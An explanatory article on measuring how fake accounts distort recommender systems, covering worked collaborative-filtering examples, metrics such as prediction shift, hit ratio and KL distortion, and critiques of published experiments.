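# Measuring the manipulation of recommender systems against a model of honest users

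## What it means to measure damage from fake accounts

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for a person, such as films, books, news articles or goods in a shop, using data about that person and others. In many of these systems, anyone with an account can rate, click or buy, and the system uses this activity to adjust what it shows everyone else. A vendor who wants more sales can therefore open several accounts and praise its own product from each. Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation since the early 2000s, and many of their findings are about how much a given number of fake accounts changes the recommendations. Measuring that change requires a baseline, which is a description of what the system and its honest users would have done without the fake accounts.

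### How a recommender learns from other people

Most of this research concerns collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings or choices from those of other users. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described an early automated version for Usenet, a worldwide collection of electronic bulletin boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and servers used the scores to predict how much each reader would like articles they hadn't read. The designers relied on the heuristic that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. They pictured the task as filling in a table of ratings with many empty cells.

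The method can be worked by hand on a small table of ratings. Five people have rated films on a scale of 1 to 5, and Ana has not yet seen Film 4.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Agreement with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Cleo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Eva | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | +0.5 |

The last column gives the correlation between each person's ratings and Ana's on the three films both have rated. Everyone's average on those films is 3. Ana's ratings differ from that average by +2, 0 and −2, and Cleo's by +2, −2 and 0. The products of their differences on each film add up to 4. Dividing by 8, the product of the lengths of the two lists of differences treated as vectors (√8 each), gives a correlation of 0.5. Ben's correlation is +1 because his differences are half of Ana's, and Dan's taste is the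 reverse of Ana's.

To predict Ana's rating of Film 4, the system starts from her average of 3 and adds a weighted average of how far the others rated the film above or below their own averages. Ben contributes 1 × (−1), Cleo 0.5 × (−1), Dan −1 × (+1) and Eva 0.5 × (+1), for a total of −2. The weights, ignoring signs, sum to 3, so the prediction is 3 − 2/3, or about 2.33. A plain average of the four ratings would be 3. The prediction is lower because Ben, the person most like Ana, disliked the film and Dan, the person least like her, enjoyed it.

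Systems that learn from clicks or reading time work on the same principle but with weaker evidence. A low rating expresses dislike, but someone who leaves a page quickly may only have found it less interesting than another page. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a 2005 workshop paper, that attacking these systems is also a different task, because an attacker cannot enter a score for a page and has to send a program through the site to imitate a visitor.

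### Two fake profiles

Now suppose the maker of Film 4 opens two accounts. Each copies Ben's ratings of the first three films and gives Film 4 a 5. Both accounts correlate perfectly with Ana, so each contributes 1 × (+2). The total rises from −2 to +2 and the weights now sum to 5, so the prediction for Ana becomes 3 + 2/5, or 3.40. The system previously predicted that she would dislike the film, but its new prediction is above the middle of the scale.

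Researchers call the added rows injected profiles, and the party who adds them a manipulator. A push attack raises an item, while a demotion attack, called a "nuke" attack in much of the literature, lowers one, usually a competitor's. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentions a third possible intent, to spoil all of a rival's recommendations until its users leave.

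The size of the change depends on the algorithm as well as on the fake accounts. Lam and Riedl tested a version of this method that discards people with negative correlations. In the table above, that rule drops Dan, and the same two fake accounts then move Ana's prediction from 2.50 to 3.75, a larger change than before. Burke and colleagues built a similar table with seven genuine users and five fake ones, and had the system copy the rating of the most similar account. The fake accounts moved the prediction for the pushed book from 0.0 to 1.0, from one end of the scale to the other.

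Two fakes among seven accounts is a high share. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) puts the usual share of injected profiles at 1% to 15%, because attacks take effort and information. But keeping that share at zero is hard. Douceur named the general problem in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about peer-to-peer networks, where one party that presents many identities can control a substantial fraction of the system. He argued that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks remain possible under any realistic assumptions. A recommender's operator could act as that authority, for example by asking users for a credit card. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Van Roy and Yan, 2009) argues that on a site that handles no payments, this would intrude on privacy and drive users away.

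GroupLens had a milder safeguard built in. Resnick and colleagues noted that a reader who rates dishonestly worsens the system's later predictions for that reader. This doesn't deter fake accounts, because nobody uses the recommendations they receive.

### The comparison nobody observes

The obvious measure of the attack on Ana is the 1.07-point difference between the 3.40 she saw and the 2.33 she would have seen without the fakes. The 2.33 is a counterfactual result, meaning one that would have occurred under a condition that did not hold. It comes from a table without the fake accounts, which the film site's operator does not have. The operator's table has seven rows, and nothing in it distinguishes Ben from his imitators. Last month's backup would not give the answer either, because honest users have also added ratings since then.

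Van Roy and Yan cite a case at Amazon, where manipulation led the system to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. The manipulation was noticeable because the pairing was absurd. If somebody had promoted another devotional book instead, customers would have had no reason to suspect anything, and estimating the damage would have required knowing which books Amazon would have shown without the manipulation.

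An experimenter who adds fake rows to a dataset can also remove them and compare the algorithm's output with and without them. But the people who produced the honest rows experienced only one of these conditions, so the comparison assumes they would have behaved identically in the other. Anyone measuring manipulation has to account somehow for how honest users would have behaved in the condition they didn't experience, and doing so involves four choices.

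One question is whom to count as honest. In the table, the answer was stipulated. Researchers usually take a file of past ratings and presume that its contributors were genuine. Lam and Riedl, whose group ran the film site MovieLens and who drew their data from it, were uneasy about this presumption. A long-standing user was convinced that people were faking ratings of new films. Lam and Riedl looked hard and found no evidence of it, but they warned that a system like theirs might already be under successful attack without its operators knowing.

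After deciding which users are honest, the researcher must decide what data they would have produced without the attack. Leaving their recorded ratings unchanged assumes that the attack did not influence them. Lam and Riedl report an earlier experiment in which users shifted their own ratings toward the prediction the system displayed, even when the experimenters had falsified it. Suppose Eva saw an inflated prediction for Film 4 and rated it 4, when she would otherwise have rated it 3. Deleting the two fake rows leaves her 4 in place and gives a prediction of 2.33 for Ana. With Eva's uninfluenced rating of 3, the prediction would have been 2.17, so the attack moved it by 1.23 points. The usual subtraction gives only 1.07 because it omits the attack's effect on Eva's rating.

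Comparing the two worlds also requires holding something fixed. The calculation above fixed Ana's history, so she had rated the same three films with the same scores whether or not the fakes were present. Van Roy and Yan do the same for the active user, the user for whom the system is making predictions and whose own ratings are not in the training data. At each step they compare two predictions made from the same history. On a running site, the histories would soon differ. If the attack lifts Film 4 to the top of Ana's list, she may watch it instead of another film, and her next rating will then be for a different film. Resnick and colleagues faced the same problem when they planned to compare prediction methods on ratings gathered under only one of them, because users who saw other scores might have read other articles and liked them. In their next trial, they asked participants to read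 and rate every article in a fixed set, so that the displayed scores would not affect which articles were rated.

A measure of damage must also specify what to score. A manipulator may care about only one product, and scoring that product alone will show the attack at its strongest. Van Roy and Yan average over all the products that a user inspects, because an operator does not know how many manipulators there are or what they want. They accept that a low average guarantees nothing about any particular product. Other researchers score the list of recommendations and ignore the predicted ratings. *PORE*, a 2023 paper on defences, describes an attack as an attempt to reduce the overlap between the items a user would receive with and without the fake ratings. Lam and Riedl counted how often the pushed films reached the first 40 places, because their logs showed that half of all recommendation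 searches on MovieLens went no further. By this measure, a rise in predicted rating from 4 to 5 matters far more than a rise from 2 to 3, since a film with a predicted 3 rarely gets near the top.

### Change, error and harm

The "damage" from an attack can mean the change in the system's output, the loss of accuracy, or the harm to users. In Ana's case, the output changed by 1.07 points, but whether accuracy fell depends on what she thinks of Film 4 after seeing it, which is not in the table. If she gives it a 2, the clean prediction was off by 0.33 and the attacked one by 1.40, so the attack made the prediction less accurate. If she gives it a 4, the clean prediction was off by 1.67 and the attacked one by 0.60, so the same change in output accidentally made the prediction more accurate.

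An attack can also change the predicted ratings of its target items a great deal while barely changing the system's overall accuracy. In one of Lam and Riedl's experiments, 100 fake accounts were added to a data set of 7,463 users and 3,404 films to promote 22 of the films. Predictions for those 22 rose by an average of 1.30 points on a five-point scale, but the system's mean error over its whole test set rose by only 0.019. An operator who watched only the mean error could easily have missed the attack, while someone who read only about the change in the 22 films might think the whole site had broken down.

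Measuring harm requires knowing what people do with recommendations, which a table of ratings does not record. Burke and colleagues describe a reader who follows a manipulated recommendation, buys the book and is disappointed. This harm requires a purchase as well as a bad prediction. If the book had only moved from 500th place to 300th in a list that she reads to the tenth line, the error would not have harmed her. Lam and Riedl count wasted time and money among the harms to users, and lost trust among the harms to the operator. When makers manipulate ratings to compete with each other, they can also cause harm that no user notices. If Ana happens to enjoy Film 4, the harm falls on whoever made the film she would have watched instead.

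The same distinction matters when building a resistant system. Van Roy and Yan give the example of an algorithm that makes one constant prediction for every user and item. If the constant is 3, its prediction of Ana's rating for Film 4 is 3 before and after the attack, and two million fake accounts would not change it. The algorithm is perfect by any measure of change in output, but it is useless to Ana because it assigns 3 to both the film she rated 5 and the one she rated 1, which gives her no reason to pick one over the other. A small change under attack is valuable only if the system's predictions were good to begin with, so a figure for robustness should appear beside one for accuracy on clean data.

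### Ways of filling the gap

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the fake accounts, so they have used several baselines instead. The simplest is an old log of ratings that they assume is clean. They add fake profiles to it and compare the system's output before and after, often by prediction shift, the change in an item's predicted rating. Van Roy and Yan replace the logged person with a hypothetical one and draw each of that person's ratings from the probabilities that the algorithm would have assigned on clean data. Others wait until honest users have tried an item and reported whether they liked it, then judge earlier ratings against those reports. In models of online shopping, honest customers react to the ranking they see, so an attack changes their clicks and purchases as well as the ranking. Some researchers simulate a population with and without the attack,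 and others use a control group on a live platform to estimate what its users would have seen and done without it.

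## Comparing recommendations before and after fake data is added

In most experiments on fake accounts, researchers start with a public dataset of past ratings or purchases, typically from MovieLens, Amazon or the games shop Steam, and treat everyone in it as honest. They train a recommender on this data to get baseline recommendations. They then add fake profiles, retrain the same algorithm from scratch, and compare the two sets of recommendations for the honest users.

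This procedure needs few resources, and other researchers can repeat it on the same file. It also contains a very simple model of honest users. The clean system learns from the honest log D, and the attacked system learns from D and the fake profiles F together. Because D is identical in both, the comparison assumes that honest users would have left exactly the same log with or without the attack.

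The assumption is reasonable for the first retraining after an attack, because the honest users made their entries before the fakes could influence them. It becomes less plausible with each later retraining, because by then people have been acting on the attacked system's recommendations. The experimenter also counts any fraud that was already in the file as honest data.

### Prediction shift and hit ratio

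Two measures account for most of the published results. Prediction shift is the average change in the predicted ratings of the items under attack:

prediction shift = (1/n) × Σ [p′(u, i) − p(u, i)]

Here p(u, i) is the clean prediction of user u's rating for target item i, p′(u, i) is the prediction after the attack, and the sum runs over all n pairs of an honest user and a target item. The hit ratio concerns lists instead of ratings:

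HR@K = (honest users with the target item in their first K recommendations) / (honest users evaluated)

The damage is the difference between the hit ratios before and after the attack. In the following example, the maker of Film 4 is promoting it to Ana and three other users. The last column gives the predicted rating a film needs to get onto each user's list.

| User | Clean prediction | After the attack | Needed for a place |
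|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.33 | 3.40 | 4.20 |
| Finn | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.40 |
| Gita | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.20 |
| Hugo | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.40 |

The four predictions rise by 1.07, 1.00, 0.30 and 0, so the prediction shift is 0.59. Only Hugo had the film on his list before the attack, and afterwards Gita has it too, so the hit ratio rises from 25% to 50%. Ana and Finn contribute most of the prediction shift, but the film still isn't on either of their lists. Gita's list is the only one that changed, although her prediction rose by only 0.30.

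Researchers also use "hit ratio" for a measure of accuracy. They hide an item that each user really chose and count how often the system places it among the first K recommendations. A high value is good for the operator, whereas a high hit ratio for a manipulator's product is bad.

### Accuracy and stability

O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative recommendation*, gave an early theoretical analysis of how well recommender systems cope with noisy ratings, including deliberately false ones. They divided this robustness into accuracy, which is whether the recommendations are still good, and stability, which is whether they are still the same. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2004), in *An Evaluation of Neighbourhood Formation on the Performance of Collaborative Filtering*, defined robustness more narrowly, as the ability to provide consistent predictions, which covers only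 stability.

Comparing recommendations from D with those from D plus F measures stability directly. It can measure accuracy only if the experimenter has held back some honest users' ratings as a test, and then only on the items those users rated.

Lam and Riedl took their first measures from O'Mahony's group, which had used the name "Power of Attack" for two different quantities. One was the average change in prediction, which Lam and Riedl renamed prediction shift. The other was the percentage of predictions that an attack failed to move to the end of the rating scale. This second measure was nearly useless for one of the two algorithms they tested, an item-based method that predicts a rating from the user's own ratings of similar items. Because this method rarely predicts a 5, the measure stayed between 99.9% and 100% for every promotion attack, regardless of the attack's other effects.

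They therefore proposed measuring the average number of target items among a user's first N recommendations. If three films tie for the last two places and one of them is a target, the target counts as two-thirds of an item. The table gives their results for promotion attacks with 100 fake accounts on the item-based method and on the user-based method that produced Ana's prediction. The better-informed fake accounts gave ratings close to each film's average, and the cruder ones gave ratings close to the average for all films. The number of target films after each attack is calculated from the percentage increases that Lam and Riedl report.

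| Algorithm | Fake ratings close to | Prediction shift | Target films in the first 40, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | each film's average | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| User-based | the overall average | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| Item-based | each film's average | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Item-based | the overall average | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

The choice of algorithm matters far more here than the choice of attack. With the user-based method, 11 or 12 of the 22 promoted films were among an average user's first 40 recommendations, and with the item-based method fewer than one was. In the item-based rows, which attack was worse depends on the measure. The better-informed fakes moved the predictions almost seven times as far as the cruder ones but gained fewer places.

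In the item-based system, a hundred crude fakes meant to demote the films made them appear more than four times as often, and predictions for the films also rose slightly. Lam and Riedl were unsure why. They had seen small examples in which an attack that lowered an item for some users raised it for others, and suspected something similar. An experimenter therefore has to look at the output, because the effect may be the opposite of what the manipulator intended.

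### What a handful of accounts can do

Lam and Riedl's 100 accounts made up 1.3% of their users. On a site with a million users, the same share would be 13,000 accounts, which many operators would notice. Researchers have therefore recently tested the effects of much smaller shares.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested shares of 0.1% and 0.05% on four public data sets. One covered Amazon's books, with 21,965 users and 20,679 titles after the researchers removed the least active users and least popular titles. They measured the hit ratio in the first 20 recommendations among a chosen group of users with similar tastes. Against a recommender based on matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of learned numbers, ten fake accounts raised the target book's hit ratio from zero to 1.14%, and five raised it to 0.38%. An older attack with the same numbers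 of accounts left it at zero.

These percentages represent very few people. Every non-zero hit ratio in this experiment is a whole multiple of 0.0952%, or one person in 1,050. If that was the size of the target group, ten fake accounts got the book recommended to twelve people, and five accounts got it recommended to four. Reaching one or two people per fake account might still repay a manipulator whose accounts cost almost nothing, but it would probably disappoint most sellers. The attack did worse when the target was a random third of the site's users. Five accounts then produced a hit ratio of 0.012%, or about one user in 8,500.

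The same percentage can also represent very different numbers of accounts. On MovieLens 1M, a data set of a million film ratings by about 6,000 people, 0.05% was one fake account. Mao and colleagues calculated their percentages from the half of each data set that they used to prepare the attack, so the fakes' share of the full data set was about half the stated figure.

*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026, measured a more selective kind of promotion, which aims to show certain items to one group of users and keep them away from everybody else. It studied a federated recommender, in which each user's device learns from that user's data and sends the server only numerical corrections to a shared model. The manipulator therefore adds false corrections instead of false ratings.

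Yan and colleagues scored both aims with an exposure ratio. For each target item, they took the users in a group who had not already chosen it and calculated the share who had it among their first K recommendations. They then averaged these shares over the target items. Leaving out users who have already chosen an item is sensible, since a system has little reason to recommend it to them again, but it means exposure ratios are not directly comparable with ordinary hit ratios.

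When the manipulator controlled 0.1% or 0.2% of users, the target items appeared in the first five recommendations of every user in the target group on all three data sets. Among the remaining users, the exposure ratio was between 3.8% and 6.3%. The 100% result is less impressive given the size of the target group. In MovieLens 100K, the smallest data set, the group appears to have had seven members, because several of its other exposure ratios in the paper, such as 42.86% and 85.71%, are exact sevenths, although a few are not.

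How selective the attack was depends on the length of the recommendation list. On Steam, the exposure ratio among users outside the target group was 6.3% for the first five recommendations and 57.7% for the first ten. An attack that looks narrowly aimed when an operator displays five games would therefore put the promoted games in front of more than half of all users if the operator displayed ten. Yan and colleagues do not give exposure ratios for the system without an attack, but those ratios were probably close to zero, since one of the rival attacks they tested had a ratio of zero in every group and data set.

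### When accuracy holds and the lists change

The attack barely changed the system's accuracy in Yan and colleagues' experiments. On MovieLens 1M, for example, the system's first ten recommendations included the film the user watched next for 7.83% of users without the attack and 7.85% with it. Yan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the attack is stealthy. Lam and Riedl had found a similarly tiny change in mean error two decades earlier.

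Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, examined how the rest of a recommendation list can change while accuracy stays about the same. Sequential recommenders use the order of a person's past choices to predict the next one. Betello trained two of them on film data from MovieLens and on visits to places in New York and Tokyo recorded by the app Foursquare. He then added fake users numbering 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the real ones. Some fake users chose items at random, some favoured popular or unpopular items, and some, in the film data only, kept to one genre. None were designed to promote a particular product.

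Betello measured accuracy mainly by NDCG, a score that rewards a system for putting the user's actual next choice near the top of the list. It stayed fairly steady, with a slow decline in some combinations of model and data and a slight improvement in others. To compare the lists themselves, he used the Jaccard index:

J = (items on both lists) / (items on at least one of them)

The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. On MovieLens 1M it was about 0.35, which means that two lists of twenty shared about ten items. For Tokyo it was close to 0, so the two models would have given users there almost entirely different suggestions, a difference that NDCG barely reflected.

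These findings are compatible because the accuracy test uses only one item per user. Betello held back each person's latest choice and checked where the system ranked it. If that item stays in fourth place, the other nineteen items on the list can all change without affecting the score. The replacements may be as good for the user as the originals, or they may be worse in ways the test doesn't measure.

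Whether the fake users caused the change is less certain. Betello compared each model trained with fakes to a model trained without them, but he doesn't mention random seeds or repeated runs, and he didn't compare two models trained without fakes. The lists might have differed a good deal even if he had trained twice on the same clean file. On MovieLens 100K, popular films made up 5.73% of the recommendations without fakes and 5.68% after he added fakes that favoured popular films. This share should have risen if those fakes were shifting the lists towards the films they favoured, so it is a serious possibility that much of the change came from variation between training runs.

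### Noise from retraining

Training a modern recommender involves chance at several points. A neural network usually starts from random numbers and processes the data in random order, so training it twice on the same file produces slightly different models. When many items have nearly equal scores, these differences are enough to reorder them. A film can therefore enter or leave a top-twenty list even when no one has manipulated the data.

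Mao and colleagues' results on MovieLens 1M show how large such variation could be. Their paper lists a clean hit ratio beside each of two attack sizes. The two clean figures for a given recommender differ, although they should be the same because a clean system contains no fakes.

| Recommender | Clean | Three fakes | Clean, listed again | One fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (matrix factorisation) | 5.36% | 6.51% | 5.82% | 6.20% |
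| ItemAE (neural network) | 5.78% | 6.20% | 5.57% | 5.99% |
| Mult-VAE (neural network) | 6.41% | 6.72% | 7.04% | 7.25% |

The two clean figures for Mult-VAE differ by 0.63 percentage points, more than the 0.21 points that the single fake account appears to have added. With three fake accounts, the hit ratio was 6.72%, higher than one clean figure and lower than the other. The paper does not explain why the clean figures differ. Randomness in training could have caused the difference, or new target users or films may have been chosen for each attack size.

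All six comparisons in the table show a rise. If rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 64 attempts. The comparisons are not fully independent, since the three recommenders share the same data and fake profiles, but the pattern is some evidence of a real effect. It is much weaker evidence for the size of that effect. The evidence is stronger for the Amazon books, because the clean hit ratio in the target group was zero both times.

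Even for the books, however, the figures vary from one part of the paper to another. In the main results for randomly chosen target users, five fake accounts achieved a hit ratio of 0.01% with the new attack and zero with the older one. A later test of whether the fake accounts could be detected used almost the same set-up, but the hit ratios were 0.19% (± 0.05) for the new attack and 0.15% (± 0.03) for the older one. The gap between the attacks in the later test was smaller than the change in either attack's result between the two tests. With ten fake accounts, the new attack had a clear lead in both tests, so its advantage is better established with ten fake accounts (0.1%) than with five (0.05%), the level the paper emphasises.

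Training repeatedly on the clean data D would measure this noise directly. The experimenter trains on D, say, twenty times with different random starts and records how much the hit ratio or the overlap between recommendation lists varies. Twenty trainings on D plus the fake data F then show whether the attacked results fall outside the clean range. Suppose two models trained on D share eleven of their twenty recommendations on average, while a model trained on D and one trained on D plus F share ten. The usual comparison would attribute all ten changed recommendations to the attack, although retraining on D alone changes nine on average.

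Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, does not make the comparison reliable. The fake rows change the size of the file and therefore the batches in which the program processes it, so the two trainings can diverge even from the same seed. A result from one seed may also be unusual.

Repeated clean runs cannot separate the effect of fake profiles from the effect of having more profiles. A recommender is supposed to respond to new users, so even honest ones will change other people's recommendations. The experimenter could set aside some honest profiles at the start, then add as many of them to a second copy of the system as there are fakes in the attacked one, with about the same number of ratings in each profile. The difference between the two systems' recommendations is the effect of what the fakes contain.

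Profiles from real people, used as a placebo, carry real information and may improve the recommendations slightly, which would make the attack look more harmful by comparison. Random profiles avoid this problem but can lower accuracy. In Betello's experiments, they reduced it more than any other kind of fake profile.

Yan and colleagues' results on MovieLens 100K include something close to a placebo, because two of the rival attacks got their target films into nobody's first ten recommendations. The unattacked system placed the held-back film in the first ten for 8.48% of the 943 users, or 80 people. That number fell to 79 under both failed attacks and to 77 under Yan and colleagues' own attack. So one of the three hits lost under their attack could easily have nothing to do with promoting the films, and with counts this small the other two could be chance.

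### Tested attacks and guaranteed limits

Better controls would make the result for each attack more reliable, but another manipulator with the same number of accounts might find a more damaging way to use them. The damage observed in an experiment is therefore only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

*PORE* proves an upper limit on the damage that any set of fake profiles of a given size can do. Its method can convert any existing recommender into one that has such a limit. If the converted system recommends N items to a user when there is no attack, it will still recommend at least r of those N under any attack with that number of fake profiles. An algorithm computes r separately for each user, based on the number of fake profiles.

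Suppose a user's list has ten items and r is 7 for an attack with 50 accounts. No attack of that size can then displace more than three items. If the most effective attack tried so far on this system displaces one item, the worst case is between one and three. A more effective attack or a tighter proof could narrow that range.

The guarantee applies to overlap between lists, so it suits attacks that aim to spoil recommendations in general. It offers less protection against an attacker promoting a single product. Even if r is 9 out of 10 for every user, the same product could take the remaining place on every list. The hit ratio would then be 100% without breaching the guarantee. A high r also does not mean that the clean list was good.

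The proof holds for any F, but it assumes that D is fixed, as it is in the experiments. If people respond to the few items that an attack inserts, the next version of D will include their responses, and the guarantee will then protect a list that the attack has already influenced.

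## An honest user simulated from the algorithm's own predictions

A before-and-after experiment takes its honest users from a particular data set, and its results hold for that data set. Van Roy and Yan wanted to prove limits that hold for any clean data and any attack, so they needed an honest user who could be defined for every possible data set. They imagined a user whose ratings come from the recommendation algorithm as it would behave without the fake accounts. They described this user in a 2009 working paper and published a journal version, *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, in 2010.

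### The thought experiment

Van Roy and Yan write Y for the clean data from honest users and Z for the data that manipulators inject. Their method needs an algorithm that gives a probability for each possible rating, such as a 90% chance that a user will like a product and a 10% chance that the user will dislike it. The imaginary user then rates products as follows.

1. The user starts with no ratings and inspects the products in a given order.
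2. The algorithm, trained on Y alone, gives the probabilities for the user's rating of the first product. A random draw from those probabilities decides the rating.
3. This rating becomes the user's history. The algorithm predicts the rating of the second product from Y and the history, and another random draw decides it.
4. The process continues in the same way through the remaining products.

A second copy of the algorithm, trained on Y and Z together, predicts each rating from the same history. Its predictions don't affect what the user inspects or how the user rates it.

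Nobody has to decide in advance what this user likes. If the first draw produces a dislike of a horror film, the algorithm may lower the probability that the user likes the next one, and later draws will tend to produce a user who dislikes the genre. Repeating the process many times creates a population with the mix of tastes that the algorithm has inferred from Y.

The clean algorithm's probabilities are exactly right for this population because they generated the ratings. Any change that Z makes to a prediction therefore makes it less accurate on average, whereas the attack on Ana's recommendations could make a prediction more accurate by accident. Real users may differ from those the algorithm predicts.

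### Kullback-Leibler divergence

To compare the clean and attacked predictions, Van Roy and Yan use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is the clean prediction and q is the attacked one, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × ln [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum runs over the possible ratings s and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rating that the user actually chose. The KL divergence is the average number of points by which the attacked prediction scores below the clean one.

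The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which prediction comes first. If the clean probability of a like is 0.9 and the attacked probability is 0.5, the divergence is 0.368, but swapping the two gives 0.511. The clean prediction comes first in Van Roy and Yan's measure because the imaginary user's ratings come from it. If the attacked algorithm gives zero probability to a rating to which the clean algorithm gives a positive probability, the divergence is infinite.

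### A worked example

Suppose the clean data indicate that users like each product with probability 0.9, regardless of what else they like. The fake data indicate a probability of 0.1, and the fake profiles are 10% of the total. The attacked algorithm combines the two sources in proportion to their weights, so its first prediction is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The clean prediction is 0.90, and the KL divergence between them is

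0.9 × ln(0.90/0.82) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.18) ≈ 0.025

The user now rates the first product, and the attacked algorithm adjusts the weights to fit that rating. A like is nine times as probable under the clean data as under the fake data, so a like raises the weight on the clean data from 0.9 to 0.988. A dislike is nine times as probable under the fake data, so a dislike cancels the nine-to-one majority of honest profiles and makes the weights equal. The next prediction is then halfway between 0.9 and 0.1.

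| First rating | Probability | Clean prediction for the second product | Attacked prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.0005 |
| Dislike | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.368 |

The expected divergence for the second product is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.368, or about 0.037. This is higher than the 0.025 for the first product, even though the algorithm now has more information about the user. Almost all of the 0.037 comes from the one user in ten who disliked the first product and now looks as much like a fake profile as an honest one.

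Most of these users will like the next few products, which moves the weight back towards the clean data. The expected divergence falls to 0.017 for the third product and 0.012 for the fourth. Distortion can therefore rise from one product to the next, but Van Roy and Yan prove a limit on the total over all products for algorithms that blend data in this way.

### Three measures of distortion

KL distortion is the average of these expected divergences over the first n products:

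KL distortion = (1/n) × Σ E[KL(clean prediction ‖ attacked prediction)]

E is the average over all the histories the imaginary user might have produced by that point, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the KL distortion over two products is (0.025 + 0.037)/2, or 0.031.

This number is hard to interpret in terms of ratings, and many algorithms produce only a single predicted score. For such cases Van Roy and Yan define root-mean-squared (RMS) distortion, which uses the difference between the two scores:

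RMS distortion = √{(1/n) × Σ E[(clean score − attacked score)²]}

If an algorithm produces probabilities, its score is the average rating under those probabilities. Van Roy and Yan put ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so an RMS distortion of 0.05 is a fifth of a star on a five-star scale.

They prove that RMS distortion is never more than √(KL distortion / 2). On a scale from 0 to 1, two scores can differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their underlying probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this half-sum to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Squaring both sides and averaging over histories and products gives the limit.

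The last measure, binary prediction distortion, applies when users can only like or dislike a product and the system has to predict one or the other. The system predicts a like if its probability is at least 0.5, and otherwise a dislike. The distortion is the average fall in the probability that this prediction is correct:

binary distortion = (1/n) × Σ [Pr(clean prediction correct) − Pr(attacked prediction correct)]

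The table gives all three measures for the example.

| Products rated | KL distortion | Limit on RMS distortion | RMS distortion | Binary distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.002 |

The binary distortion is zero over the first two products because the attacked system still predicts a like every time. Even after a user dislikes the first product, the system's predicted probability of a like for the second is exactly 0.5, which counts as a like. One more fake profile would lower that probability to just below 0.5. The system would then predict a dislike for these users, who are one in ten, and be right about them 10% of the time instead of 90%. Binary distortion over two products would rise from zero to 0.04, while the other two measures would hardly change.

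Binary distortion can exceed RMS distortion under Van Roy and Yan's definitions, although they state that it never does. Suppose the clean probability of a like for the first product is 0.90 and the attacked probability is 0.49. The clean system predicts a like and is right 90% of the time, while the attacked system predicts a dislike and is right 10% of the time. The binary distortion is therefore 0.80, and the RMS distortion is 0.41.

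The mistake is in a step of the proof that uses the attacked system's own probabilities to calculate how often the system is right. In the thought experiment, the user's ratings follow the clean probabilities, so an attacked probability of 0.49 doesn't mean that 49% of users will like the product.

Twice the RMS distortion is a correct limit on the fall in accuracy. An attack can change a correct prediction into an incorrect one only by moving the probability across 0.5. When it does, the probability moves at least the distance from its clean value to 0.5, and accuracy falls by exactly twice that distance. Any guarantee about the percentage of correct predictions that relies on Van Roy and Yan's inequality needs the same factor of two.

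### Why the algorithm supplies the ratings

The more orthodox way to simulate an honest user would be Bayesian. A researcher would start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the populations of users that might exist. They would update it on the clean data and on each rating from the active user, then use the updated probabilities to draw the next rating.

That can be a very large calculation. Van Roy and Yan's experiments involved 500 films and five possible ratings, so there were 5⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of opinions about the films, a number with 350 digits. A prior belief has to cover every way a population might be distributed over those sets. Van Roy and Yan note that the updated beliefs can be difficult to represent and may require too much computation to be practical.

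Van Roy and Yan use the recommendation algorithm as a substitute. In their account, the algorithm encodes the prior belief, and its prediction from Y and the user's history approximates the updated belief. In an earlier version of the paper, they did not make this argument and said only that the process reflects "how we would think honest users behave" given the algorithm and the clean data.

The substitution works best for an algorithm built on an explicit model of the population. Other algorithms may make predictions that contradict each other. Suppose an algorithm gives Film A a 50% chance of a like and, if the user likes it, gives Film B an 80% chance. Then 40% of simulated users who see A first will like both films. The same algorithm might give B a 60% chance when B is shown first and, if the user likes it, give A a 50% chance, so only 30% would like both. No single population can match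 both percentages, so the simulated honest user's likes depend on the order in which the films are shown.

Van Roy and Yan call an algorithm probabilistic if the order does not affect the population it implies. Their theoretical limits apply to certain algorithms of this kind, but they also define their measures of distortion for other algorithms.

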